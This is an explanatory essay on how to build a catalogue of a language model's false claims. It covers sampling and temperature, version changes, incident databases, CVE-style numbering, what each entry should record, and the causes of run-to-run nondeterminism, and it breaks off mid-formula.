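# Can a language model's known errors be catalogued when its answers vary and its versions change?

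## What a catalogue of a model's errors would be, and what stands in its way

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI and Google train these models on very large collections of writing and let the public ask them questions. Some of the answers are false, and researchers, journalists and volunteers have kept public lists of such answers since the early 2020s. A catalogue of a model's errors is an organized list of this kind. Each entry records one false claim, meaning a statement in a model's answer that a named, dated reference source contradicts. The entry also includes the evidence that the model made the claim, any measurements of how often it does so, and the claim's current status.

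Publishers have long printed errata for books, and programmers keep lists of software bugs. Both kinds of list depend on errors that can be found again. Every copy of an edition has the misprint on the same page, and a bug in a numbered release usually recurs when someone repeats the steps. A deployed language model's errors are much harder to find again, because it can answer the same question correctly now and incorrectly a minute later, and a different model may be running under the same name in a few months.

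### How a model produces an answer

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the question and any part of the answer already written. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a special token that marks the end.

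A chatbot's answers vary by chance because it generally uses sampling, which means choosing each next token at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. A setting called temperature makes the choice more or less random. If a token has probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ it has probability $p_i^{1/T} / \sum_j p_j^{1/T}$. Suppose the only possible tokens are "No" at 70% and "Yes" at 30%. "Yes" comes up about 16% of the time at temperature 0.5 and about 40% at temperature 2. It never comes up at temperature 0, because the software always takes the most likely token. One early token can settle the whole answer. If the answer starts with "Yes", the probabilities of all later tokens depend on that "Yes", and a fluent justification tends to follow.

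*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists 157 short prompts with the continuations given by GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model. Most of the tests come in pairs, one at temperature zero and one at 0.7 with some further adjustments. In one prompt, a child's mother was in Barcelona at the birth and the father was in Tokyo. The continuation at zero correctly placed the birth in Barcelona, while the sampled one placed it in Tokyo. In another, a dining table was too wide for a doorway. The sampled continuation was sensible (take the table apart), while the one at zero was to remove the door and saw it in half. Temperature zero therefore removes the randomness, but the most likely continuation can still be wrong.

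### The system around the model

Most people use a model through a chatbot such as ChatGPT, where the provider (the company that serves the model) chooses the settings. Programmers can also reach many models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the model and receive the answer. An API often lets them set the temperature, and sometimes lets them request a snapshot, a fixed version of the model with its own permanent identifier.

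The difference matters for anyone who writes down errors. In an online argument about a paper on GPT-4's reasoning failures, the forum commenter dereg objected that the paper's author had tested GPT-4 through ChatGPT and so run the two together. A serious evaluator, in dereg's view, would have used the API and pinned one of the two snapshots then on offer. A forum comment is weak authority, but the point is sound. An error in ChatGPT is an error of a whole system, and several parts of that system can change:

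- the weights, which are the numbers that training sets and from which the model computes its probabilities;
- the system prompt, a text that the provider places before the user's question, usually out of sight;
- filters, which block or replace certain questions and answers;
- web search and other tools, which put fresh material in front of the model;
- routing, the software that decides which of several models will handle a question.

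Even this list is incomplete. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to give nonsensical answers. In *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI traced them to a bug in the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. After an attempted optimisation, some code gave incorrect results on certain configurations of graphics processors.

A user sees only the answer and can rarely tell which part of the system produced it. Two readers commenting on *An AI Odyssey, Part 2* (2026), a blog post on prompting, explained contradictory answers differently. One pointed to routing, hidden differences in system prompts and the availability of tools. The other pointed to the mathematics of the model itself, in which a small disturbance can lead to a different result. Both explanations could be right, and the answers alone would not show which one applied.

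### The first public lists

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. More than a million people tried it within days, and many posted its mistakes on social media. On 2 January 2023 a GitHub user, giuven95, began collecting such examples in a repository called "chatgpt-failures", titled *Failure archive for ChatGPT and similar models* (giuven95, 2023). A few days later Gary Marcus, a scientist and author, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, opened a larger collection that anyone could add to.

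*Large Language Models like ChatGPT say The Darnedest Things* describes how contributors reported a model's errors. Each contributor had to name the model, describe the error briefly, supply either a screenshot or the text, and leave an email address, which stayed private. They could also add a category for the error, a link and further comments. Anyone could read the results as a spreadsheet.

Part of Marcus and Davis's reasoning was about access. Reports of errors were scattered across social media, few people knew how wide the range of errors was, and if OpenAI kept its own records, outside scientists could not see them. The rest was about the difficulty of testing. Answers to the same prompt vary at random. They can also depend on irrelevant features of the training data. Marcus and Davis cited a finding by Razeghi and colleagues that models do better at arithmetic with numbers that are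 common in that data, such as 24, than with rarer ones, such as 23. Since OpenAI had not released ChatGPT's training data, nobody outside the company could tell whether a right answer merely echoed a similar example, and so, they wrote, "no single example can suffice". The range of possible tests is also too wide for any one person, and they had themselves tested language models for three years without thinking to check whether the models could count.

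They warned that anyone who reran their published examples might get the same wrong answer, a different wrong answer or the correct one. They called their categories rough and arbitrary, included entries they did not find fully convincing, and left out correct answers.

The form also did not require the date of the run, the version, the settings, the number of attempts or a source showing that the answer was false. Most of the early rows give the model only as "ChatGPT". One contributor, Rolf Schwitter, pasted in four answers to the same puzzle about choosing a flat, all with the same choice but each with a different explanation. However, the entry is listed under "GPT-3", while its text labels the answers as ChatGPT's.

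That omission soon mattered because ChatGPT was changing quickly, with three updates in two months. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT update for improved factuality and math skills* (2022) reported one in mid-December and, in a later addition, another on 30 January. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Update Brings Improved Accuracy* (2023) counted the "Jan 9 version" as the second update since launch. The Decoder noted that by the end of January users could read the version under the input box, so a contributor could have copied it in a few seconds.

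The volunteer list on GitHub handled this better in one respect, because giuven95 noted which items failed to reproduce on a version of ChatGPT only weeks newer. A GitHub list also inspired Ali Borji's *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (2023), which sorts errors by type. Borji warned that failures might vanish in newer versions and recorded one that the 30 January version had already fixed. The paper went through eight versions between 6 February and 3 April.

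Other errors remained after the same update. Search Engine Journal found that ChatGPT still misidentified the taller of the basketball players Shaquille O'Neal and Yao Ming, although it gave both heights correctly. A user who retried arithmetic problems that ChatGPT had previously got wrong received wrong answers again. A record-keeper therefore could not tell from an announcement of "improved factuality" which entries to close.

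Neither list seems to have stayed active for long. The last change to chatgpt-failures came on 7 April 2023, three months after the repository opened, and a directory's check in August 2024 found nothing newer. What happened to the Marcus and Davis corpus is less clear. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, republished the announcement, and Sean McGregor, who led a public database of AI incidents, asked to mirror the entries. Davis kept testing models, and *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists Davis's dated studies up to July 2025, but not the corpus.

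People kept making such lists after both had ended. Fox, in *AI in Business & Entrepreneurship*, invited professionals to submit errors from their own work and credited the Marcus and Davis project as the inspiration. Van Gilst (2025), in *When AI Fails*, started another volunteer list on GitHub. Journalists keep lists too. Indicator justified its *35 notable AI fails from 2025* by arguing that people increasingly treat chatbots as publishers, so chatbots' mistakes deserve the same scrutiny as a newspaper's. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) sorts errors by type instead of collecting single transcripts. It uses a language model to assign each error to exactly one category in a taxonomy, which produces a chart of kinds of failure. Such a chart may well go out of date more slowly than a list of examples, but readers cannot use it to check whether a particular model still makes a particular false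 claim.

### What an entry can claim

Much of the confusion around these lists comes from entries that don't make clear how much is being claimed. The weakest claim is that the model once gave this answer. A genuine transcript proves it, and no later update can make it untrue. A single answer may be enough to matter to a person whom a chatbot has accused of a crime. But one transcript is weak evidence about the model, since almost any system that samples its answers will sometimes produce something odd.

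A stronger claim is that the model tends to give this answer, and an early example shows why this claim needs care. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, describes how the writer Gary Smith asked GPT-3 four times in January 2022 whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. Two answers were yes, one was no, and one was a question about whether Smith had a TV. In March he asked twice more and got a sensible no both times. Answers to other questions improved overnight. On 18 March, for instance, GPT-3 gave no definite answer on whether a quarterback should lie down before throwing a football, and on 19 March it answered no. Smith concluded that OpenAI's contractors were rewriting bad answers by hand.

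OpenAI denied it, and Smith accepted the correction. One commenter had a simpler explanation, that GPT-3's answers vary even within a day. GPT-3 was asked repeatedly whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, another question on which it had seemed to improve overnight. Its answers on the same day ranged from "a match" to "either a match or a bat". Comparing a single answer from each of two days therefore shows almost nothing about whether the model was repaired.

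Luck is a less likely explanation for the difference between January and March. If GPT-3 still had the one-in-four chance of answering correctly that Smith's January runs suggested, it would give two right answers in a row only about one time in sixteen. GPT-3 also gave eight silly answers to one question in January, but the same sensible answer every time in March. The system had probably changed, and the blog post acknowledges that an unannounced update was possible, but Smith's records could not show what had changed.

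Claims about a model's tendencies also go out of date, because genuine transcripts from an old version may not describe the current one. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, used Marcus's lists of GPT errors as evidence of progress, since newer models no longer made most of them. Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails*, called the argument true but limited.

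The hardest assertion to support is that the model gives the answer at a measured rate. For a single false claim, the natural measure is the recurrence rate, which is the share of repeated runs under stated conditions in which the model makes the claim. A list of errors cannot supply this rate because it does not include the total number of runs. Davis (2022), in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, described the results as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and left out about ten runs of one story in which GPT-3 had been right. The 2020 collection includes 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but Marcus and Davis called these counts "essentially meaningless" because they had first tried the prompts on a game that ran on GPT-3 and dropped every one that it handled well.

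Small numbers can be informative when the conditions are clear. In *Tests of Awkward Questions*, Davis (2023) gave one named version of GPT-3 six stories that were not meant to contain an awkward question, and the model found an awkward question in five of them. The psychologist Michal Kosinski had put the rate of such false alarms at 0.2. If that rate were right for these stories, and each were an independent trial, the chance of at least five errors in six would be $6 \times 0.2^5 \times 0.8 + 0.2^6$, or about 0.0016. Davis inferred that the stories must differ systematically from Kosinski's. The test estimates how often the model goes wrong on questions of a certain kind. Each story was run only once, so the test doesn't show how often the model would repeat any one of the five mistakes.

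Three things make it hard to support either of the stronger claims with a transcript. The same system can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. A small change in the wording of a question can make a false claim appear or disappear. Providers also replace or alter systems while keeping the same name, sometimes through a silent update, which is a change in behaviour that they do not publicly tie to a named version and date.

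## Writing an entry: what counts as one error and what to save

A record-keeper first has to decide what one entry stands for. In an invented example, 10,000 people ask a chatbot in one month when the Ostrey Bridge opened. The city's records give 1932, and so do 9,500 of the answers. Of the rest, 400 give 1923 and 100 give 1935.

If each entry is the transcript of one conversation, that month adds 500 entries. If each entry is a question paired with a false claim, it adds two, one for 1923 and one for 1935. If each entry is a class of failures, such as "wrong dates for buildings", it adds at most one, and probably none, because the class will already be on the list.

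A transcript proves only that the chatbot gave the wrong answer once, and even 500 transcripts of it can't give an error rate without a count of the correct answers. A class of errors helps people compare models, but it is too broad to check against a source, and it stays on the list even after an update corrects the answer 1923. A pair, meaning the question and its wrong answer, can be tested by anyone who asks the question again and counts how often 1923 comes back. The pair is therefore the best unit for most purposes, with the transcripts filed under it as evidence and the class added as a label.

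Pairs have their own weakness because people word the same question differently. If a keeper opens a new entry for each rewording, such as "How old is the Ostrey Bridge?", the catalogue will soon have dozens of entries about one wrong year. But lumping all the wordings together may hide that only one of them triggers the error. It is safer to group the transcripts under the false claim and save the exact wording with each.

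### Incidents, issues and variants

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, had the same counting problem. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes its original design, which gave all reports about one event the same number. Incident 3, for example, grouped 18 reports on the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes. Incidents had numbers but no titles, partly because descriptions tend to change as people learn more.

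Two years after the launch, the database held more than 300 incidents, and its editors had a backlog of reports that described a danger but no harmful event. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed three definitions:

- An incident is an "alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated".
- An issue is a harm that somebody expects or suspects from an AI system, although it has not happened yet or nobody has found it.
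- A variant is an incident with the same causes and the same AI systems as a known incident, and with similar harms.

They explained the need for variants with a case from the backlog. The database had received at least nine reports about facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. None included a known misidentification, so under the new definitions they described an issue. The first known misidentification would be an incident. If people then reported every later one, the editors would soon fall behind on indexing and classifying them by hand, so each would become a variant of the first.

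Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale. McGregor and colleagues named GPT-3 among the systems that produce thousands of incidents nobody reports. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that a popular application has millions of users a month, so even a small chance of a hallucination (a fluent but false statement) can affect thousands of people.

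Variants, the cases grouped under an incident, were hard to cite because only the incident had a permanent web address. McGregor and colleagues solved this with a longer identifier, NAMESPACE:INCIDENT#.VARIANT#. The namespace is the body that issues the number, so AIID:3.2 would mean variant 2 of incident 3 in the AI Incident Database. They included the namespace because they expected countries to set up their own databases, and two databases might each have an incident 3. A number without a variant still refers to the incident as first reported, so old citations remain valid.

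In a blog post that December, McGregor and colleagues proposed a second use for variants. A large collection of them would show which inputs had led to harm, and developers could use them as safety tests. McGregor and colleagues planned to collect bad generated text first. Unlike other incidents, variants can enter the AI Incident Database without having been reported elsewhere, so a user's own transcript can qualify.

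Most false claims still fall outside the incident collection. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which sets out the current rules for editors, usually classes a wrong answer that nobody relied on as an issue or a product error. Possibly none of the 500 wrong answers about the Ostrey Bridge would count as an incident. But if a souvenir maker relied on one, stamped 1923 on 5,000 plaques and had to scrap the plaques, that would probably count, because the guide treats financial loss as a harm.

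The test for a variant is also too coarse for a list of errors. It requires variants to involve the same system, and Atherton and McGregor define a system broadly enough to include its interface, tools and data. Two reports that name only "ChatGPT" could therefore count as involving the same system, even if OpenAI had replaced the model between them. The identifier is easier to adapt, since the main number can stand for the pair of question and false claim, and the number after the point for one transcript.

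### The comparison with software vulnerabilities

McGregor and colleagues took the distinction between a harm and a risk from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public numbering system for software security flaws. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), approved organizations, many of them software suppliers, give each flaw a permanent number and publish a record of it. The record must name at least one affected product and cite a public source other than itself, and it should list the versions in which the supplier has fixed the flaw. Flaws that a supplier can fix independently of each other should get separate numbers, but products that share the same faulty code share one number.

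Much of this would work for false claims. A permanent number lets a journalist and a provider be sure they are discussing the same error. One entry can cover many models and give each its own status, as CVE records do with "affected", "unaffected" and "unknown". "Unknown" is especially useful because nobody can test every model at once. An authority that withdraws a published CVE record must explain why, and a catalogue of errors will need the same rule for its own mistakes.

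A software flaw usually stays in a given version until a patch removes it, but a language model may make a false claim in some runs and not others. The entry for a false claim therefore needs a count of runs, and one correct answer does not show that the error has been fixed. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) makes a related point about spam filters. Users expect a filter to miss some emails, so a report of one missed email is of little use. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get past the filter.

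Cattell and colleagues also note that most consumer models run on a company's own servers. Users cannot easily see which version they are using, and they cannot reproduce a problem once the company has dealt with it. Flaws that exist only in hosted services can still get a CVE number, and CVE has a tag for them. But OpenAI (2025), which can issue CVE numbers for its own products, generally does not reserve them for flaws on its servers, and its policy excludes hallucinations altogether. Excluding hallucinations is reasonable because, under CVE's rules, behaviour that has no effect on security should not get a number.

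Asking whether two errors can be fixed independently doesn't help much in telling them apart either. A programmer can often find the lines of code behind a bug and change only those, but usually nobody can identify the weights that produced "1923", and retraining changes many answers at once. A catalogue therefore has to separate its entries by what the answers claim rather than by their causes.

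Cattell and colleagues propose a wider category, the "flaw", for unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. This works well for a model whose maker has described it in detail, but less well for false claims, because a provider can warn users that its chatbot makes mistakes and then argue that no particular mistake was unexpected. That defence is harder to make when the only test is whether a source contradicts the answer.

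### Deciding that a claim is false

Editors of the AI Incident Database can leave many factual disputes open because they record allegations, and Atherton and McGregor tell them to write "reportedly" or "allegedly" where the facts are not settled. A catalogue of errors cannot do this, because calling an answer an error means judging it wrong. Each entry must therefore name the source that contradicts the answer, quote the relevant passage and give its date.

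Atherton and McGregor's ranking of sources is a good starting point. They prefer primary documents, such as court filings or official investigations, followed by independent reports with clear sourcing. For the bridge, the city's register is better than a newspaper article that repeats it. Another chatbot's answer should not count, since it may contain the same mistake.

Many facts, unlike an opening year, change over time. Suppose someone asks on 3 May whether the Ostrey Bridge is open to cars, and the chatbot answers yes. If the city closed the bridge on 10 May, the answer was true and there is no error to record. If the city had closed it on 20 April, the answer was false, even though it may have been true when the provider trained the model. A note can list old training data as the likely cause. An entry about a fact that can change needs the date of the answer, the date of the source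 and the date for which the claim has to hold.

Changing facts also spoil later tests. If the bridge reopens in July, the chatbot may still answer yes and now be right, although nobody has changed the model. The keeper can avoid this by asking whether the bridge was open on 3 May, but that is a new question, and the model may respond to it differently. A true answer can also become false, and the keeper can then date an entry from the day it did. There is a precedent in CVE, whose rules allow an authority to treat an old encryption method as a new vulnerability when faster computers make it insecure.

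Reputable sources sometimes disagree about a fact. Suppose trams began to cross the Ostrey Bridge in December 1931 and the mayor opened it to cars in May 1932. Sources could then give either year for its opening. The catalogue should not list 1931 as an error, but it can keep 1923, which contradicts both sources. If a provider or a reader later produces a good source for 1923, the keeper can tag the entry "disputed", as CVE does. Whoever applies the tag must explain the dispute in the record.

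Someone still has to decide whether a reported error is real. In CVE, the supplier often decides first. If a flaw is already public and the supplier declines to assign it a number or does not respond within 72 hours, a body higher in the CVE hierarchy must judge whether the flaw exists. Anyone may dispute the outcome. A provider that judged its own model's false claims would have a conflict of interest. Cattell and colleagues warn that vendors might reject valid reports on statistical grounds that outsiders cannot check, and that other reports may look damning without revealing a flaw. They propose an independent panel to settle such disputes. For a simple fact, such as the year a bridge opened, two people checking the source separately would be enough. A panel makes more sense for medical claims or accusations against living people, where the dispute may be entirely about which source to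 use.

### What to save

An entry needs enough detail for a stranger to repeat the run as closely as the provider allows:

- **Full prompt and conversation.** Save every earlier message, uploaded file and standing instruction, because any of them can change the answer.
- **Settings.** Save the temperature and other options, including defaults, and whether web search was on.
- **Time.** Give the date, the hour and the time zone.
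- **Account type.** Note whether the account was free or paid and whether the chatbot could draw on past conversations.
- **Model identifier.** Copy it exactly as the provider gave it, since a product name is not enough.
- **Raw output.** Keep the complete text, with any links or search results that came with it.
- **Reference source.** Quote the passage, give its date and keep an archived copy.

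A screenshot leaves out most of this. It shows the part of a conversation that fits on the screen and perhaps a product name. It rarely shows the settings or the exact version, and it can omit an earlier message in which the user told the chatbot to answer wrongly. It is also easy to fake, because anyone can edit a web page in a browser before taking the screenshot. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to avoid screenshots whose origin they cannot trace. A screenshot is still worth keeping next to the text, since it shows any warning the user saw.

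Researchers who use language models have faced the same gaps. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 85 conference papers. Eighteen of them used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five of the 18 had materials complete enough to run, and none of those five fully reproduced the original results.

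The guidelines by Baltes and colleagues require researchers to report the exact model version, the settings they chose and the date of the study. Researchers should also report default settings, because a provider can change them later. They must publish their prompts, and they should archive full logs of prompts and answers where privacy allows. The guidelines compare these logs to interview transcripts, because both a person and ChatGPT may answer the same question differently two months later.

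Baltes and colleagues want researchers to acknowledge the gap when a provider hides something, such as the system prompt. A catalogue's keeper should likewise write "unknown" in the field, since a blank might only mean that nobody looked. If time is short, the keeper should save the raw output first, because they can often look up a version or a source later but may never get the same answer again.

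The seed and the system fingerprint are also worth saving when they are available. A seed is a number that sets the starting point for the random choices in sampling. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* advises programmers who want repeatable answers to send the same seed, prompt and settings each time. OpenAI also returns a system fingerprint, a code that helps users notice changes in how it has configured the model. Baltes and colleagues include both in a sample sentence for researchers to copy. It lists version 0125-Preview of GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure service, a temperature of 0.7, the seed 23487, the date 10 January 2025 and the fingerprint fp_6b68a8204b.

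Saving the seed and the fingerprint does not guarantee that an answer can be reproduced. Microsoft warns that answers can vary even when both are the same. Baltes and colleagues add that a fingerprint only helps people detect a change, because users cannot go back to an earlier configuration. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns that the available settings also differ between models, particularly the newer reasoning models. In a forum thread, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user complained that OpenAI had deprecated the seed in one interface and left it out of a newer one.

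Downloadable models are easier to identify exactly. Baltes and colleagues give the example of a Llama model with its tag and checksum, a short code computed from the model's files. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the same files and run them again, though the same settings do not always produce the same answers.

### An invented entry

The entry for the Ostrey Bridge might look like this, with every name and number made up. ERR is the catalogue's namespace.

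| Field | Entry ERR:214 |
|---|---|
| Question | When did the Ostrey Bridge open? |
| False claim | The Ostrey Bridge opened in 1923. |
| Reference source | Ostrey City Council, *Register of Structures*, 12 January 2026, item 88: "Opened to traffic 14 May 1932." Archived copy saved on 2 October 2026. |
| Date for which the claim has to hold | Any date after the opening |
| Disagreement between sources | A local history gives December 1931, when trams began to cross. No known source gives 1923. |
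| Class | Wrong date |
| Checked by | Two editors, separately, on 2 October 2026 |
| Status | Seen twice; recurrence rate not yet measured |

Two transcripts support it. A user found the error in the provider's app, and an editor then asked the same question through the API.

| Field | ERR:214.1 | ERR:214.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Phone app | API |
| Time | 1 October 2026, 19:42 UTC | 2 October 2026, 09:15 UTC |
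| Account | Free; past conversations on | Paid developer account |
| Earlier conversation | Two messages about a weekend in Ostrey, saved in full | None |
| System prompt | Unknown | None sent by the editor |
| Model identifier | "Example Chat"; version unknown | example-chat-2026-08-20 |
| Settings | Web search off; others unknown | Temperature 1 (default); seed 4127; web search off |
| System fingerprint | Unknown | fp_31c09 |
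| Raw output | "The Ostrey Bridge opened in 1923 and was the city's first steel bridge." | "It opened in 1923." |

The entry proves that the app and the API each gave the wrong year once, but not that both were running the same model. The app's version is unknown, and two different models could easily have learned the same wrong year from similar training data.

The first answer also makes a claim about the city's first steel bridge. The register does not mention steel, so ERR:214 does not cover that claim. If an editor finds a source that contradicts the claim, it will need its own entry.

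An answer of 1935 would get a new entry, ERR:215, because it is a different false claim. An answer of 1932 would not get a new entry, but the editor should still save it with ERR:214 because it counts towards the recurrence rate.

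## Asking the same question again: measuring how often the error recurs

Entry ERR:214 records that a chatbot twice gave 1923 as the year the Ostrey Bridge opened, and its status line lists the recurrence rate as unmeasured. To measure it, an editor can send the same question to the same model many times, each time in a new conversation, and count how often the model answers 1923. The editor needs to know why the answers differ in order to choose the settings and interpret the count. Some of the variation is deliberate, and some is a side effect of how providers run their computers.

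### Sampling

The deliberate part is sampling. The model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token $i$ has the score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model has written "It opened in 19", and the only possible next tokens are "32", with a score of 2, and "23", with a score of 1. At temperature 1, "23" has a probability of $1/(1+e)$, or about 27%. At temperature 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score, "32".

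As Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the software makes the draw with a pseudo-random number generator, so the model would give the same answer every time if the probabilities, the software and the seed stayed the same. On a provider's servers, however, the probabilities can shift slightly from one run to the next.

### Rounding, batches and other people's traffic

A widely cited explanation of these shifts is Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post that the AI company published in September 2025. It involves four steps:

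1. **Computers round.** They store each number with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. But 4 + 4 is 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.
2. **The hardware divides up long sums.** A model's scores come from sums with thousands of terms. A graphics processor (GPU) has many cores, and the way the software divides a sum among them sets the order of the additions.
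3. **Batch size changes the division.** A server handles several users' requests together in a batch. In a large batch, each core can work through whole sums. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several of them.
4. **Traffic sets the batch size.** The number of requests in a batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

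Many programmers had attributed the varying answers to the first step combined with chance, assuming that the cores finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab tested this by multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, and the results were identical to the last digit. A server would also return the same answers if it received exactly the same batch again, but a user cannot arrange this because the other requests in the batch come from other users.

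The remedy is batch invariance, which means programming the calculations so that the additions for one request always happen in the same order, whatever the batch size. To test it, Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. Without batch invariance, the model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 answers, ending with Feynman's date of birth and the word "in". The next words were "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other eight. With batch invariance, all 1,000 texts were the same.

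The fix slows the software down. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds on the standard software and 42 seconds on the best batch-invariant version. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a worse case, in which only one of the 11 requests a server was handling needed a repeatable answer. That request forced the whole batch through the slower calculations and cut the server's output by 56%. Slowdowns like these give a provider with millions of customers a reason to leave batch invariance off.

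Like batching, caching can be a hidden influence on a model's answers. Many servers store intermediate results from earlier prompts and reuse them when a new prompt begins with the same words. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this on open models, running one request at a time to rule out batching effects. Repeated runs matched in every token with reuse switched off, but with it on, an answer could depend on what the server had stored from earlier requests.

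### Different texts, same claim

A record-keeper who compared the Feynman answers word for word would count 80 different results but find no disagreement about his birthplace, because Queens is part of New York City. Nicholson's *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) also compares wording. It divides the number of distinct texts by the number of runs, so its figures cannot show how often a fact changed. At temperature 0, this share was 24% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for a small Llama model. At temperature 0.7, it was nearly 99% for both.

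In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) used prompts that asked whether documents about blood glucose meters met a regulatory requirement. Each answer had to include a label such as "Satisfied" or "Not satisfied". Suzuki ran an open model, Gemma 4, on one GPU and sent it eight requests at a time. Without batch invariance, the text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, but the label changed on only five. Turning on batch invariance eliminated all the variation and made the run take 18% longer.

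A changed label still matters, and it can result from a small difference early on. A reasoning model reasons at length before it answers, so one different token near the start can change the reasoning that follows. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) always took the most likely token and changed only the batch size and the number and type of GPUs. The accuracy of one small reasoning model still varied by up to 9%. An editor should therefore compare the claims in the answers instead of the wording, and should not assume that a claim is stable because most of the differences look cosmetic.

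This noise affects some claims more than others. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four open models 50 times in each configuration and recorded the token probabilities. The noise shifted the scores by similar amounts everywhere, but it noticeably shifted only probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8.

This is because, under the softmax formula at temperature 1, a small change $\delta$ in a token's score changes its probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\delta$. If the score rises by 0.1, a probability of 50% becomes 52.5%, while one of 99% becomes only 99.1%. So if the model gives "23" a probability of 99%, it will output 1923 almost every time, however busy the servers are. If "23" and "32" are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can decide which year a user sees at temperature 0.

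At ordinary temperatures, sampling usually varies the answers far more than run-to-run changes in the token probabilities do. Fu and colleagues found that only about 1% of the token probabilities they tracked moved by as much as five percentage points across 50 runs. An editor would need hundreds of runs to notice a change of that size.

### What temperature zero hides

Testing at temperature 0 can hide or exaggerate an error, though an editor might prefer it because it seems to give a single clear result. In the example above, "23" has a probability of 27% at temperature 1, so more than a quarter of users at that setting would get 1923. At temperature 0 the model would answer 1932 every time, and the editor would close the entry. If "23" had a probability of 55% instead, every run at temperature 0 would be wrong, although nearly half of users at temperature 1 would get the right year.

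Temperature 1 is a common default. AWS's *Request and Response*, for example, lists it as the default for Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon's cloud. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), the average failure rate on repeated safety prompts rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. Testing only at temperature 0 would have understated the failure rate at temperature 1 by more than a quarter.

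The distortion also affects averages over many questions. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites Miller's example of true/false questions, where lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. The model itself hasn't changed, but its accuracy rises to 100% on a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and falls to 0% on one it used to get right 40% of the time.

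On many current models the editor can't set the temperature to 0 anyway. Suzuki tested seven commercial models in October 2026, each through two routes, such as the developer's own API and a cloud company's. Eight of these 14 combinations rejected temperature 0. Four more, all Google's, accepted the setting but ignored it. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation says that model ignores the setting, and DeepSeek's documentation says the same of its reasoning model. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking an economics exam, reports a check in which the model gave the same correct answer twice at temperature 0, but with different working.

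Only one of Suzuki's models, Claude Haiku 4.5, really ran at temperature 0. Its label still changed on four of the 70 prompts through Anthropic's API and on none through Amazon's cloud, a difference small enough to be chance. But the full text changed on 31 prompts through Anthropic's API and on two through Amazon's cloud, which is too large a difference to be chance. The record should therefore name both the model and the service it was run through.

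The main measurement should use the default settings, since those are usually the closest an editor can get to what ordinary users see. Where the model allows it, a few runs at temperature 0 also help, because they show which answer the model reaches by taking the most likely token at each step.

### How many runs are enough

Before starting, the editor should set the number of runs and decide what counts as a false answer. Stopping as soon as 1923 appears would inflate the rate, and so would counting the two original transcripts, which are in the catalogue only because they were wrong. An answer that gives no year counts as a run but not as an error. A script can search the answers for "1923", but someone should read the matches, because an answer such as "It opened in 1932, not 1923" is correct.

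Suppose the editor runs the question 20 times and gets 1923 seven times. The measured rate is 35%, but another 20 runs might well give five or ten. A confidence interval shows how uncertain the estimate is. The Wilson interval is a good choice for rates. If $k$ of the $n$ runs give the false answer, the limits of the interval are

$$\frac{1}{n+z^2}\left(k + \frac{z^2}{2} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}\right)$$

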